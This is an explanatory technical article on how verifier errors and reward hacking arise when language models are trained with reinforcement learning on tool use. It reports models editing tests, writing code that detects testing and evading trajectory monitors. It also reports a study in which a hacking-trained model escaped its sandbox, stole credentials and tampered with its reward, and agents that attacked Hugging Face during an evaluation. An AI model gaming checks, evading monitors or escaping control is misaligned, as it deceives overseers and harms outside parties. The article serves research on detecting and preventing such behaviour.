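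Some faults involve the environment as well as the test. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, corrected 28 tasks. One called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of Spark SQL, another database language. Other tasks failed because the environment had changed over time or the computing resources were unsuitable. After the corrections, every task had been solved.

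### What random errors do

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, $b$ the false-negative rate and $p$ the share of a model's responses that are right. Suppose for now that the verifier's errors are random, so that $a$ is the same for every wrong response and $b$ for every right one. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, right responses earn $1-b$ on average and wrong ones earn $a$. The expected observed reward is

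$$E[\tilde r] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

A better model gets a higher expected reward as long as $a + b$ is below 1. If $a + b$ equals 1, the verdict carries no information, and if it is above 1, the worse model gets the higher expected reward.

If $a = 0.1$, $b = 0.2$ and $p = 0.3$, the verifier passes 31 per cent of the attempts. If training raises $p$ to 0.4, it passes 38 per cent, so a true gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 7. Detecting the gain with the same confidence takes about twice as many attempts as with a perfect verifier.

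Preference pairs suffer more visibly. Out of 100 attempts, the verifier's verdicts would be:

| | Really right | Really wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Failed | 6 | 63 | 69 |

If we pair a random pass with a random failure, the pass is really right with probability 24/31, and the failure is really wrong with probability 63/69. Both labels are correct in about 71 per cent of pairs, so those pairs are correctly ordered. In another 27 per cent, the responses are both right or both wrong, so neither is truly better. Only 2 per cent are reversed, because that happens only when both labels are wrong.

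The proportions depend on the model's ability, even when the verifier stays the same.

| Share of responses that are right | Correctly ordered | No true difference | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| 30% | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| 90% | 33% | 66% | 1% |

Most of the weakest model's passes are bad responses that passed by luck, and most of the strongest model's failures are good responses that the verifier rejected. A dataset built from either model's responses would consist largely of pairs that give no useful training signal, whereas a perfect verifier would order every pair correctly.

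Random errors also limit how confident a reward model should become. When one response is right and the other wrong, correctly ordered labels outnumber reversed ones by $(0.8 \times 0.9)/(0.1 \times 0.2)$, or 36 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best gap between the two responses' scores is then $\log 36$, about 3.6, whereas perfect labels put no limit on the gap.

GRPO has another weakness when every attempt at a request is wrong. Four wrong attempts should all get an advantage of zero, but with $a = 0.1$ there is a 34 per cent chance that the verifier passes some and fails others. Usually it passes just one, and that wrong attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, as much as a single right attempt would. If the errors are random, the verifier will pass different mistakes in different groups, and the effects will average out over many groups.

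### Errors that depend on the response

Errors don't average out if the verifier makes the same one every time. Suppose the online shop's model writes the right refund in 30 of 100 attempts, writes a gift-card refund in 7, and makes other mistakes in the remaining 63. A verifier passes all the right refunds and gift-card refunds and rejects everything else. Its false-positive rate is 7 in 70, so $a$ is 0.1, as in the example of random errors.

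Here the right refund and the gift-card refund both earn 1. If the verifier's errors were random, a gift-card refund would earn 0.1 on average and the right refund much more, so training would favour the right one. If training removes everything that fails and keeps the two passing responses in the same ratio, the model ends up giving 81 per cent right refunds and 19 per cent gift cards. The verifier then passes every response, so its false-positive rate has risen from 10 to 100 per cent, although its code hasn't changed. The gift-card share could be higher if that response is easier to learn.

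Systematic false negatives make good behaviour rarer in the same way, as with the lookup of city names in the Lisbon conversation.

The delayed flight in τ-bench is worse. If each attempt either correctly follows the policy or wrongly sends the 150-dollar certificate, the verifier labels every attempt incorrectly. The false-negative and false-positive rates are both 1, so their sum is 2, and training on the task would teach the model to break the policy. GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so the sum for each request determines the direction of the update. A benchmark-wide average could hide this problem, because the sum across all tasks might be well below 1.

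An impossible task does much less damage, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. OSWorld's missing battery is probably an example. A test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention would also be harmless if the name were impossible to guess, but a model may remember it. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release history. Training on such a task would reward recall of one particular project over skill at repairing software.

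### Correcting for known error rates

Cai and colleagues tested two ways of correcting for verifier errors in GRPO training on reasoning tasks, one of which they call a backward correction. It replaces the observed reward with one that has the right average. For random errors, the formula above can be solved for such a reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a pass gets a reward of 1.29 and a failure gets −0.14. A right response passes 80 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. The average for a wrong response is 0. The formula also makes rewards more variable, especially when $a+b$ is near 1, because it then divides by a very small number.

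The forward correction instead reweights each response so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier. It requires only the false-negative rate, $b$. Suppose passes get a weight of $b$ and failures a weight of $b - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. Right responses then have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones have an average of −0.7. Training lowers the probability of wrong responses, which shifts that probability to the right ones. A different false-positive rate would change the size of the average update but not its direction.

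Both corrections improved results with artificial errors and with real verifiers' errors, and the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent. Cai and colleagues also used an appeals mechanism to estimate the false-negative rate during training, so it didn't have to be known in advance. In the shop, an appeal might send a sample of failed refunds to a slower, more careful check.

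If errors are random, though, the uncorrected reward already moves the model in the right direction on average. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update, and the factor $1-a-b$ only makes the step smaller. The benefit of a correction must then come from changing the size and steadiness of the updates, or from balancing requests with different error rates. GRPO would cancel the correction if the backward formula were applied to every attempt in a group first, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

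Neither method can correct the gift-card error. The verifier gives both refunds the same verdict, so any correction based only on the verdict gives them the same reward. Telling them apart requires more information, such as the customer's payment record.

This limits how far results from mathematics carry over to tool use. In mathematics, a checker typically compares a final answer with a stored one. It may reject a correct answer written in a different form, but such errors have little to do with whether the reasoning was sound. A wrong method also rarely produces the right number by accident. Treating the errors in mathematics as random is therefore a fair approximation.

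In the tool-use audits, errors cluster around particular tasks and behaviours, such as silence, an unusual route or a second credit card, so a single pair of false-positive and false-negative rates for the whole training set would describe them badly. Long conversations are also more likely to be wrongly failed, because tests like BFCL's require every turn to pass. If the check wrongly fails 5 per cent of correct turns, independently of one another, a perfect ten-turn conversation fails about 40 per cent of the time. The false-positive rate can also change quickly as the model learns, as the gift-card example shows, so an estimate made before training may be badly out of date by the end.

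## What happens when a model learns to pass the check without doing the task?

Suppose the online shop rewards its model whenever the refund tool returns `"status": "refunded"`. This check doesn't verify which order the model refunded or where the money went, so wrong refunds can also earn the reward, and training can make them a habit. Earning the reward without doing what the shop wanted is called reward hacking. A model can do this without intending to deceive anyone.

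### How a rare shortcut spreads

A gift-card refund passes this check as easily as the right refund, and may pass more often. Suppose gift-card refunds always go through, but the bank declines one card refund in five, perhaps because the card has expired. After a decline, the model should ask the customer what to do, but asking produces no success message, so the attempt gets no reward.

The simplest way to train on a check is to keep the attempts that pass, train the model to imitate them, and repeat. If behaviour $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the attempts and passes with probability $f_i$, and the model imitates perfectly, its share after one round is

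$$p_i' = \frac{p_i f_i}{\sum_j p_j f_j}$$

The denominator is the overall pass rate, so any behaviour that passes more often than average becomes more common. Suppose the model initially chooses the gift card in 1 of 100 attempts and the original card in the other 99.

| Rounds of training | Gift-card refunds | Attempts that pass | Customers refunded to their card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80% | 79% |
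| 10 | 9% | 82% | 73% |
| 20 | 47% | 89% | 43% |
| 30 | 89% | 98% | 9% |

The pass rate rises throughout, while fewer and fewer customers get the refund they asked for.

GRPO also favours above-average attempts, though the KL penalty limits how common a shortcut can become. Under the RLVR objective, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its expected reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a pass earns 1, the gift card's expected reward is 0.2 higher, so its odds grow by a factor of $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of gift cards rises only from 1 to 7 per cent, but with $\beta = 0.02$ it reaches 99.6 per cent. A stronger penalty also limits the improvements the shop wants.

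In the formula, a share of zero stays at zero, so a shortcut can spread only if the model sometimes tries it. This may be why experiments disagree about how easily reward hacking starts. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a test with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. By contrast, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites *Countdown-Code*, where 1 per cent of cheating in the imitation data was enough to prime a model for severe hacking in later reinforcement learning. It also cites Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a test of agents with tools, where reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

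Most of the detailed evidence comes from coding agents, which use tools such as a terminal and a file editor. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed attempts by one of its models to repair software. In 4.3 per cent of them, the model retrieved an existing solution instead of working one out. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3 per cent of the time, against 60.0 per cent for all attempts. One round of the simple training above would raise the shortcut's share from 4.3 to 5.2 per cent. The higher pass rate doesn't prove that the shortcut helped, because the model may have used it more on easier tasks.

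The team had already blocked some obvious ways to pass without doing the task by removing later changes from the projects' histories and cutting off network access where a task didn't need it. Perhaps as a result, attempts that included tampering with the tests or the evaluation software passed less often than average.

### Tasks that only a shortcut can pass

Shortcuts spread fastest where honest attempts rarely pass. If honest attempts pass 5 per cent of the time and a shortcut passes 50 per cent, the odds of the shortcut relative to an honest attempt grow tenfold in one round. The extreme case is an impossible task, which does little harm in GRPO until one attempt passes by a shortcut. Training then reinforces that shortcut over the honest failures.

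Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such tasks in *ImpossibleBench* to see what models that had finished training would do. They altered the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written description, and told the models to follow the description. In the shop example, the customer would ask for a refund to the card, but the test would require a gift card. So a model can pass only by breaking its instructions. One version of each problem has a single wrong expected value, and another has two tests that contradict each other. For the 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, they checked that neither the original fix nor an empty one could pass.

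GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected a wrong value and 54 per cent of those whose tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the short algorithmic problems whose tests expected a wrong value. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that behaved differently when it was being tested.

Several remedies helped, though unevenly. The table gives cheating rates on the versions with contradictory tests.

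| Remedy | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and report the fault | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and report the fault | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

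The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for all models, but they then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored their performance on those tasks. It reduced cheating most in models that cheated mainly by editing the tests, but it didn't stop models from writing code that recognised them.

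These results are for models from 2025, and later ones may cheat less. According to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 per cent of a different set of impossible coding problems, and 20.0 per cent when the prompt warned against it. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0 and 37.5 per cent, respectively.

Developers can apply the same idea in training by giving credit for justified refusals. If the bank declines the card, the shop's verifier should accept a message that says so and asks the customer for another payment method. Developers can also remove unsolvable tasks. The Qwen Team had a language model inspect each task and its tests, and found that tasks no attempt had solved were faulty much more often than the rest. Unsolvable tasks also featured in the most serious incident so far, in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked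 the company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

### Tests kept out of training

A model can't learn to satisfy a test that never affects its reward, so a hidden test can reveal what the visible ones miss. Zhao and colleagues used this to measure how far passing the tests overstates the quality of a program. Their 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system. The agent sees a description and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as real use would. If $s_{\text{val}}$ is the share of visible tests that a program passes and $s_{\text{test}}$ the share of hidden ones, the gap is

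$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

A correct program has a gap of zero, and each task comes with one that passes both sets.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test scores at the 90th percentile, where the worst tenth of runs begins, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size predicted the gap only loosely.

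In one case, an agent had to write a compiler. An early version actually compiled programs and passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. A later version stored the expected results of the visible test programs instead. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept it because its visible score was higher. This happened without any training, only by selecting the best-scoring attempt, so best-of-n selection could fail in the same way.

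Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share information. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but much of it could come from agents that tried to do the task and failed. This may also explain why the weaker models in their study had larger gaps, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. Somebody has to read the code to tell whether an agent cheated or failed, because both can produce the same gap.

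Adding the missing tests to the visible set had mixed results. For one database task, adding tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points. For the compiler, adding tests widened the gap by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed.

A shop could apply the method to the four predicates for a refund by rewarding the model for the right refund method, the right amount and no extra refunds, and using the rule against looking up strangers' orders only for evaluation. If violations of that rule rise along with the reward, training is teaching something unwanted. The shop could then add the rule to the reward, but it would need a new hidden test to replace it.

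### Monitoring the trajectory

The Qwen Team says a verifier should be scalable (practical to run on every attempt), faithful (measuring what the user wants), and robust (still accurate as the model learns to exploit it). The shop's success-message check is only scalable. The team argues that most methods meet two of the three criteria: tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what the user wants; human reviews are faithful and robust but too expensive; and LLM judges are scalable and faithful but exploitable.

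The team's own results cast some doubt on the robustness of tests. When it trained a model on test results alone, 28.57 per cent of the model's attempts at three versions of SWE-bench passed using a suspected shortcut. The final code can't show how the model obtained it, so the team added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory, including commands, network access and the files the model opened or edited. Attempts that match a known suspicious pattern receive a lower reward during training.

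After each stage of training, a language model reviews a sample of recent attempts, with priority for those that passed the tests or set off the monitor. The team adds any recurring new shortcut to the monitor's list of patterns before the next stage.

With the monitor, the share of attempts that passed through a suspected shortcut fell to 0.56 per cent. Clean passes, which are those the monitor didn't flag, rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits these changes to the monitor together with the filter for faulty tasks, but the table behind the figures compares training with and without the monitor. Adding the clean and flagged passes gives the ordinary pass rate, in per cent:

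| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | All passes, monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 65.7 | 36.5 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 67.2 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 50.4 | 33.4 | 50.3 |
| Average | 68.8 | 61.1 | 40.2 | 60.5 |

The monitored model scores almost 8 points lower on the tests, so a developer who chose between the two by pass rate alone would pick the model that cheats.

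A clean pass is one that the monitor didn't flag. If the model learned a shortcut that matches no known pattern, the monitor would miss it both during training and in these results. The regular updates should reduce this risk, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong and Engels, 2026) found that monitors could in some cases bring reward hacking back to its level before training, but that models could also learn to evade highly accurate monitors.

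Monitors also miss a good deal of cheating before any model has trained against them. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to find the cheating in a set of transcripts. Both caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on short problems, but on the SWE-bench tasks Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. Some of the cheating they missed came with a plausible excuse, such as the need to stay compatible with older software.

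Combining checks helps to the extent that they miss different things. If Sonnet misses half of the cheating, Opus misses 35 per cent and their errors are independent, only 17.5 per cent would escape both. But the two models come from the same company and read the same transcripts, so they probably accept many of the same excuses. It is better to combine checks that use different evidence. For the shop, the payment provider's record would be useful because it doesn't come from the tool that writes the success message. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined hidden tests, LLM judges, detection of edited test files and human review, and concluded that the best automatic method depends on whether the aim is to limit the errors that cheating causes or to find every instance.

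### Searches that make no difference

A search agent can earn its reward while ignoring what it finds. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. They describe the usual reward for such agents as

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ rewards well-formed calls, $R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards a correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Suppose a model remembers who directed a certain film. It can make a correctly formatted search, ignore the results, write down the name and earn the full reward. The habit does harm later, when the model's memory is wrong and the search results are right.

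One sign of the problem is a narrowing choice of tools. Ma, Huang and colleagues measure it with

$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$ and $K$ is the number of tools. With four tools, equal use gives 1, and sending 97 per cent of calls to one tool and 1 per cent to each of the others gives 0.12. The value fell steadily when they trained an agent called DeepResearcher with the usual reward. That is weak evidence by itself, because one tool may simply be the best for most questions.

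A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the model reacts. In their method, every search result has an identifier. After each search the model must state whether the results were helpful and, if they were, cite the ones it used. A program checks that the statement is consistent and that the identifiers exist. Since a model could cite results without using them, training also replaces some cited passages with irrelevant text and computes

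$$R_{\text{pt}} = q - q'$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model calls the original results helpful and $q'$ is the probability after the replacement. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. A model that doesn't react earns nothing. When the model has called the results unhelpful, training inserts a relevant-looking passage instead and rewards a rise. A third reward, which uses an LLM judge, first favours answers that the cited evidence supports and gradually shifts towards correct answers.

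On seven question-answering benchmarks, the resulting model scored 4 to 11 points higher than DeepResearcher trained with the same tools. Adding a useless tool lowered its score on biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The two models differed in more than their rewards, since the new model had first been trained to imitate examples from GPT-5. Better answers are also only indirect evidence that a model uses searches better. The replacement test measures whether the evidence affects the model's statement about helpfulness, so a model could pass it and still answer from memory.

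### Misbehaviour beyond the training tasks

Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*) tested this at Anthropic by training a large model on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew to be exploitable. They intended the run as a plausible stand-in for real training without serious efforts to prevent hacking.

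The model learned to exploit its training environments, and it also misbehaved in other settings. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward, and it tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. Qi, Wright and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent real incidents.

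The study concerns only one model, trained on environments chosen for their faults, and the attacks took place in simulations. Comparing the model with its earlier version shows that the training changed it, but this comparison alone can't separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of so much additional reinforcement learning. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of attempts to gain reward beyond the current task.

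The model appeared well behaved when no grader was apparent and misbehaviour offered no reward, and the researchers report that ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of the problem. A shop that tested such a model in everyday customer conversations might therefore notice nothing wrong.

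## What can be done when correctness has no ready test?

The online shop can write a program to check whether a refund reached the right card, but not whether an apology was any good. Five kinds of tool use are hard to test, for different reasons.

Suppose the shop's manager asks for a report on why returns rose in September, and a model queries the orders, reads customer comments and writes two pages. Many different reports would be good, so no single stored report can serve as the standard. The facts can also change. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a reward computed from an old copy of the web still credits a model for confidently retrieving an outdated fact.

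Free-text arguments are just as hard to verify. In a call to `send_email(to, subject, body)`, a program can compare the address with the customer's record and search the body for "118", but it can't check whether the body is clear, tactful and true.

Sometimes the request doesn't settle what the user wants. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) includes a request for "the date of our campaign with the biggest engagement rate", but three campaigns in the user's database are tied for the highest rate, at 15 per cent. The model could report all three, pick the latest or ask the user, and whoever writes the answer key has to guess which the user would prefer.

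Other results occur outside the test environment. During training, a refund changes one line in a copy of the shop's database, but the copy can't show whether a real bank would pay the money or whether the customer would shop there again.

Finally, a call may be unnecessary. Suppose a model is asked to read a clock in a photograph. It rotates the picture, which was already upright, then rotates it back and gives the right time. Both calls parse and run, and the answer is correct, so every check passes even though the rotations took time and money.

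### Splitting an answer into claims

A report has no single right version, but many of its statements can be compared with known facts. MCP-Atlas does this for 1,000 tasks, which run on 36 real servers with 220 tools. Experts wrote a list of claims for each task, 4.7 on average, that a correct answer must contain. An LLM judge compares each claim with the model's final answer and gives it a score $s_i$ of 1 if the answer covers it, 0.5 if it covers part of it and 0 otherwise. With $m$ claims, the result is

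$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i$$

and the model passes if its coverage is at least 0.75.

The campaign request also asks for the abstract of a paper on advertising controls, so it has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, the three-way tie, the three starting dates and the three localities (national or international). A model that finds the paper but reports only one campaign fails, since even half credit for each of the last three claims gives 3.5/5, or 0.7. A model that gets all three localities wrong but everything else right scores 0.8 and passes. The choice of threshold matters a good deal, since raising it to 0.9 lowers the best model's pass rate from 82.2 to 71.2 per cent.

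Claim scoring, like an end-state check, lets the model choose its own sequence of tool calls, and it also catches mistakes made after the calls. Bandi and colleagues had a language model diagnose about 6,900 failures. It attributed 63.3 per cent to errors such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining results wrongly, and the rest to the tool calls. By the published percentages, Claude Opus 4.7 failed fewer tasks than Opus 4.6 (209 against 232), but more of its failures came from combining results wrongly (about 52 against 20). A check on calls alone would miss most of those errors.

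The scores depend somewhat on the judge. Three judges passed 65.4, 63.9 and 62.3 per cent of attempts on average, and the results for individual models varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Opus 4.7 ranked second under one judge and fifth under another. Agreement among judges is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three could accept the same wrong answer.

Using coverage as a reward would expose a more serious weakness. The judge reads only the final answer and one claim, and it deducts nothing for false statements that no claim mentions. Like text matching, it can therefore reward a lucky guess or an answer that lists several possibilities. Its instructions also allow it to accept numbers within 5 per cent of the correct one, a reasonable margin for a population figure but too loose for a refund amount.

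The lists also require a lot of expert work, at 4.6 hours per task and 4,600 hours for the whole benchmark. Some of their claims will go out of date because the servers are live.

### Simulating the database with a language model

End-state checks need a working database, and building one takes months. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, keep the end-state check but replace the database with language models. They work at PayPal and call the method Proxy State-Based Evaluation. For the refund, it would work like this:

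1. A person or program writes a scenario. It states what the customer wants and knows, what the records contain (order 118, 40 dollars, paid by card), what they should contain at the end and how the agent should behave.
2. One language model plays the customer. Another plays the tools and writes their responses from the scenario and the current state.
3. After each call, a state tracker, also a language model, reads the whole conversation so far and writes down what the database would now contain. A lookup changes nothing, and a refund counts only if the tool's response reported success.
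4. At the end, an LLM judge compares this proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent completed the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault. A second judge looks for facts that the simulated tools or customer invented.

Chuang and colleagues use "verifiable" to mean that people can inspect the evaluation and trace it to explicit requirements, not that a program checks the result against a real record.

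They report that people and the LLM judges agree more than 90 per cent of the time, based on 50 conversations that two experts labelled independently. Agreement among both experts and the judge was 82.7 per cent on whether the agent completed the goal, and 94.7 per cent on each of two labels for invented facts. These three figures average 90.7 per cent, which may be the source of the reported figure. A reward depends mainly on goal completion, where agreement was lowest. The agreement on invented facts is less impressive than it looks, because the judge found them in only about 1 per cent of conversations, and a judge that never reported any might have done nearly as well.

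The percentages are also odd, since shares of 50 conversations should be multiples of 2 per cent. They are consistent with an average over the three pairs of raters. If Chuang and colleagues calculated them that way, all three raters agreed on goal completion in only 37 of the 50 conversations, or 74 per cent.

In a separate sample of 50 steps, people judged the tracker's state correct 92 per cent of the time. The tracker rereads the whole conversation at each step, so it can recover from a mistake.

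Scores depend more on the judge here than in MCP-Atlas. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge lowered all five tested models' scores by 5 to 12 points. The models' ranking stayed the same, so comparisons within this benchmark are more reliable than the scores themselves.

The simulation also produced useful training data. With GPT-5 as the judge, a model with 30 billion parameters completed 65.6 per cent of unseen scenarios before training. It completed 77.3 per cent after imitating conversations in which GPT-5 had succeeded, but only 67.1 per cent after imitating its own successes. With Gemini as the judge, imitating GPT-5 produced a larger gain, from 53.8 to 71.9 per cent, so the model had not merely learned what the GPT-5 judge accepts.

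But all of these tests took place in simulation. A real payment service can time out, reject a card or enforce a rule that the scenario's author forgot. When Chuang and colleagues removed facts from the scenarios, the simulated tools and customers produced more made-up facts. A model trained on these would learn how a language model simulates a payment service, which may not match how a real one behaves.

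### Rubrics and judges

Checking the facts and the database isn't enough for an apology email, because tone and clarity matter too. One answer is a rubric, a list of criteria that an LLM judge applies one at a time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the usual way of turning the verdicts into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A negative weight marks something the response should avoid. For the email, the shop might give 3 points for saying that the order is late, 3 for the new delivery date, 1 for an apology and −2 for promising compensation that the shop doesn't offer. An email that meets the first three criteria and doesn't make the false promise scores 7/7. Adding the promise lowers the score to 5/7, or 0.71.

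*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes instructions that require each criterion to describe one observable behaviour, such as a tool call or a check that the agent skipped. A criterion is useful only if a judge would answer differently for successful and failed runs. "The agent looked up the delivery status before writing" meets this standard, but "The agent was careful" probably doesn't.

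Some developers train tool-using models with a judge's rubric-based scores as the only reward. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), GPT-5 writes one rubric per task before training, and a cheaper judge model scores every trajectory against it. Small judges with these rubrics gave a stronger and more stable training signal than frontier models with a generic grading instruction. This makes the method affordable for long trajectories, where judging can cost more than the rest of training.

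Rubrics can also supplement hard checks. The developers of Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, used verifiable rewards for tasks that a program could check and rubric-based judgements for others. A shop could combine the two within a single call by giving the email zero if the address or order number is wrong, however well it is written, and otherwise letting the judge score only the body.

### How models exploit a rubric

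In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of long training against a rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, without tools. One judge, either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the reward. Three frontier models then reviewed the responses against the same rubrics.

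Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to the training judge. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three reviewers rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The model also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

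The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the shop example, a judge might accept an email that apologizes but gives no new delivery date, when the criterion requires both. It might credit an explanation of the delay that the email only hints at, or accept "your refund is on its way" when the criterion requires the number of days. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many.

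A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, reviewers who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while reviewers who graded without one preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that reward including something, and every criterion in the data had a positive weight, so nothing penalized padding.

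The same experiments produced a warning sign that needs no second judge. The researchers put the rubric into the model's prompt, sampled answers and compared how likely the model was to write them with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods narrows as the model learns to follow the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the reviewers' scores. The training reward kept rising, so it would have given no reason to stop.

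Several recent methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout removes a random subset of criteria at every training step, so the model never trains twice against the same rubric. Dropping criteria can't add a missing one, such as a penalty for false promises. RubricArmor itself repairs faults in the rubric before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Success is also hard to measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for exploitation by comparing the training judge with a stronger one, but notes that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either.

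### Measuring whether a call helped

To find out whether a call was worth making, one can compare what happens with and without it. Toolformer, a 2023 method by Schick and colleagues, did this with ordinary text. A model inserted possible tool calls into existing documents, and the researchers kept a call only if

$$L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}} \geq \tau$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the text that follows and $\tau$ is a fixed margin. For example, take the sentence "12 shirts at 17 dollars each cost 204 dollars". If the model gives "204" a probability of 0.1 by itself and 0.9 after seeing a calculator's result, the loss on that number falls from 2.30 to 0.11. With a margin of 1, the call stays.

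This rule needs no human labels, but it depends on the document being right. If the document gives last year's price, a search that returns today's price raises the loss, so the rule discards a useful call. It also cannot evaluate an action such as a refund, which is useful for reasons other than predicting text.

Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, compare whole attempts. Their model answers questions about images and can crop them, read text in them or count objects. Before reinforcement learning, they measured whether tools help the model on each question:

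1. The model answers 16 times without tools. If it is right at most 8 times, the question is a candidate for tool use.
2. It then answers each candidate 8 more times with tools available but optional. Let $g$ be the number of correct attempts that used a tool, and $d$ the number of correct attempts that didn't.
3. If $g \geq 2$ and $d \leq 1$, a successful attempt with tools will earn a bonus of $w = 0.5$. If $g = 1$, the bonus is 0.2.
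4. Questions that the model answered correctly 9 to 15 times without tools also enter the training set, with no bonus.

The reward during training is then

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + w\,R_{\text{tool}} - 0.05\max(0, n-6)$$

where $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correct format. $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 if the answer is correct and the model used at least one tool without an execution error. The last term penalises every call after the sixth.

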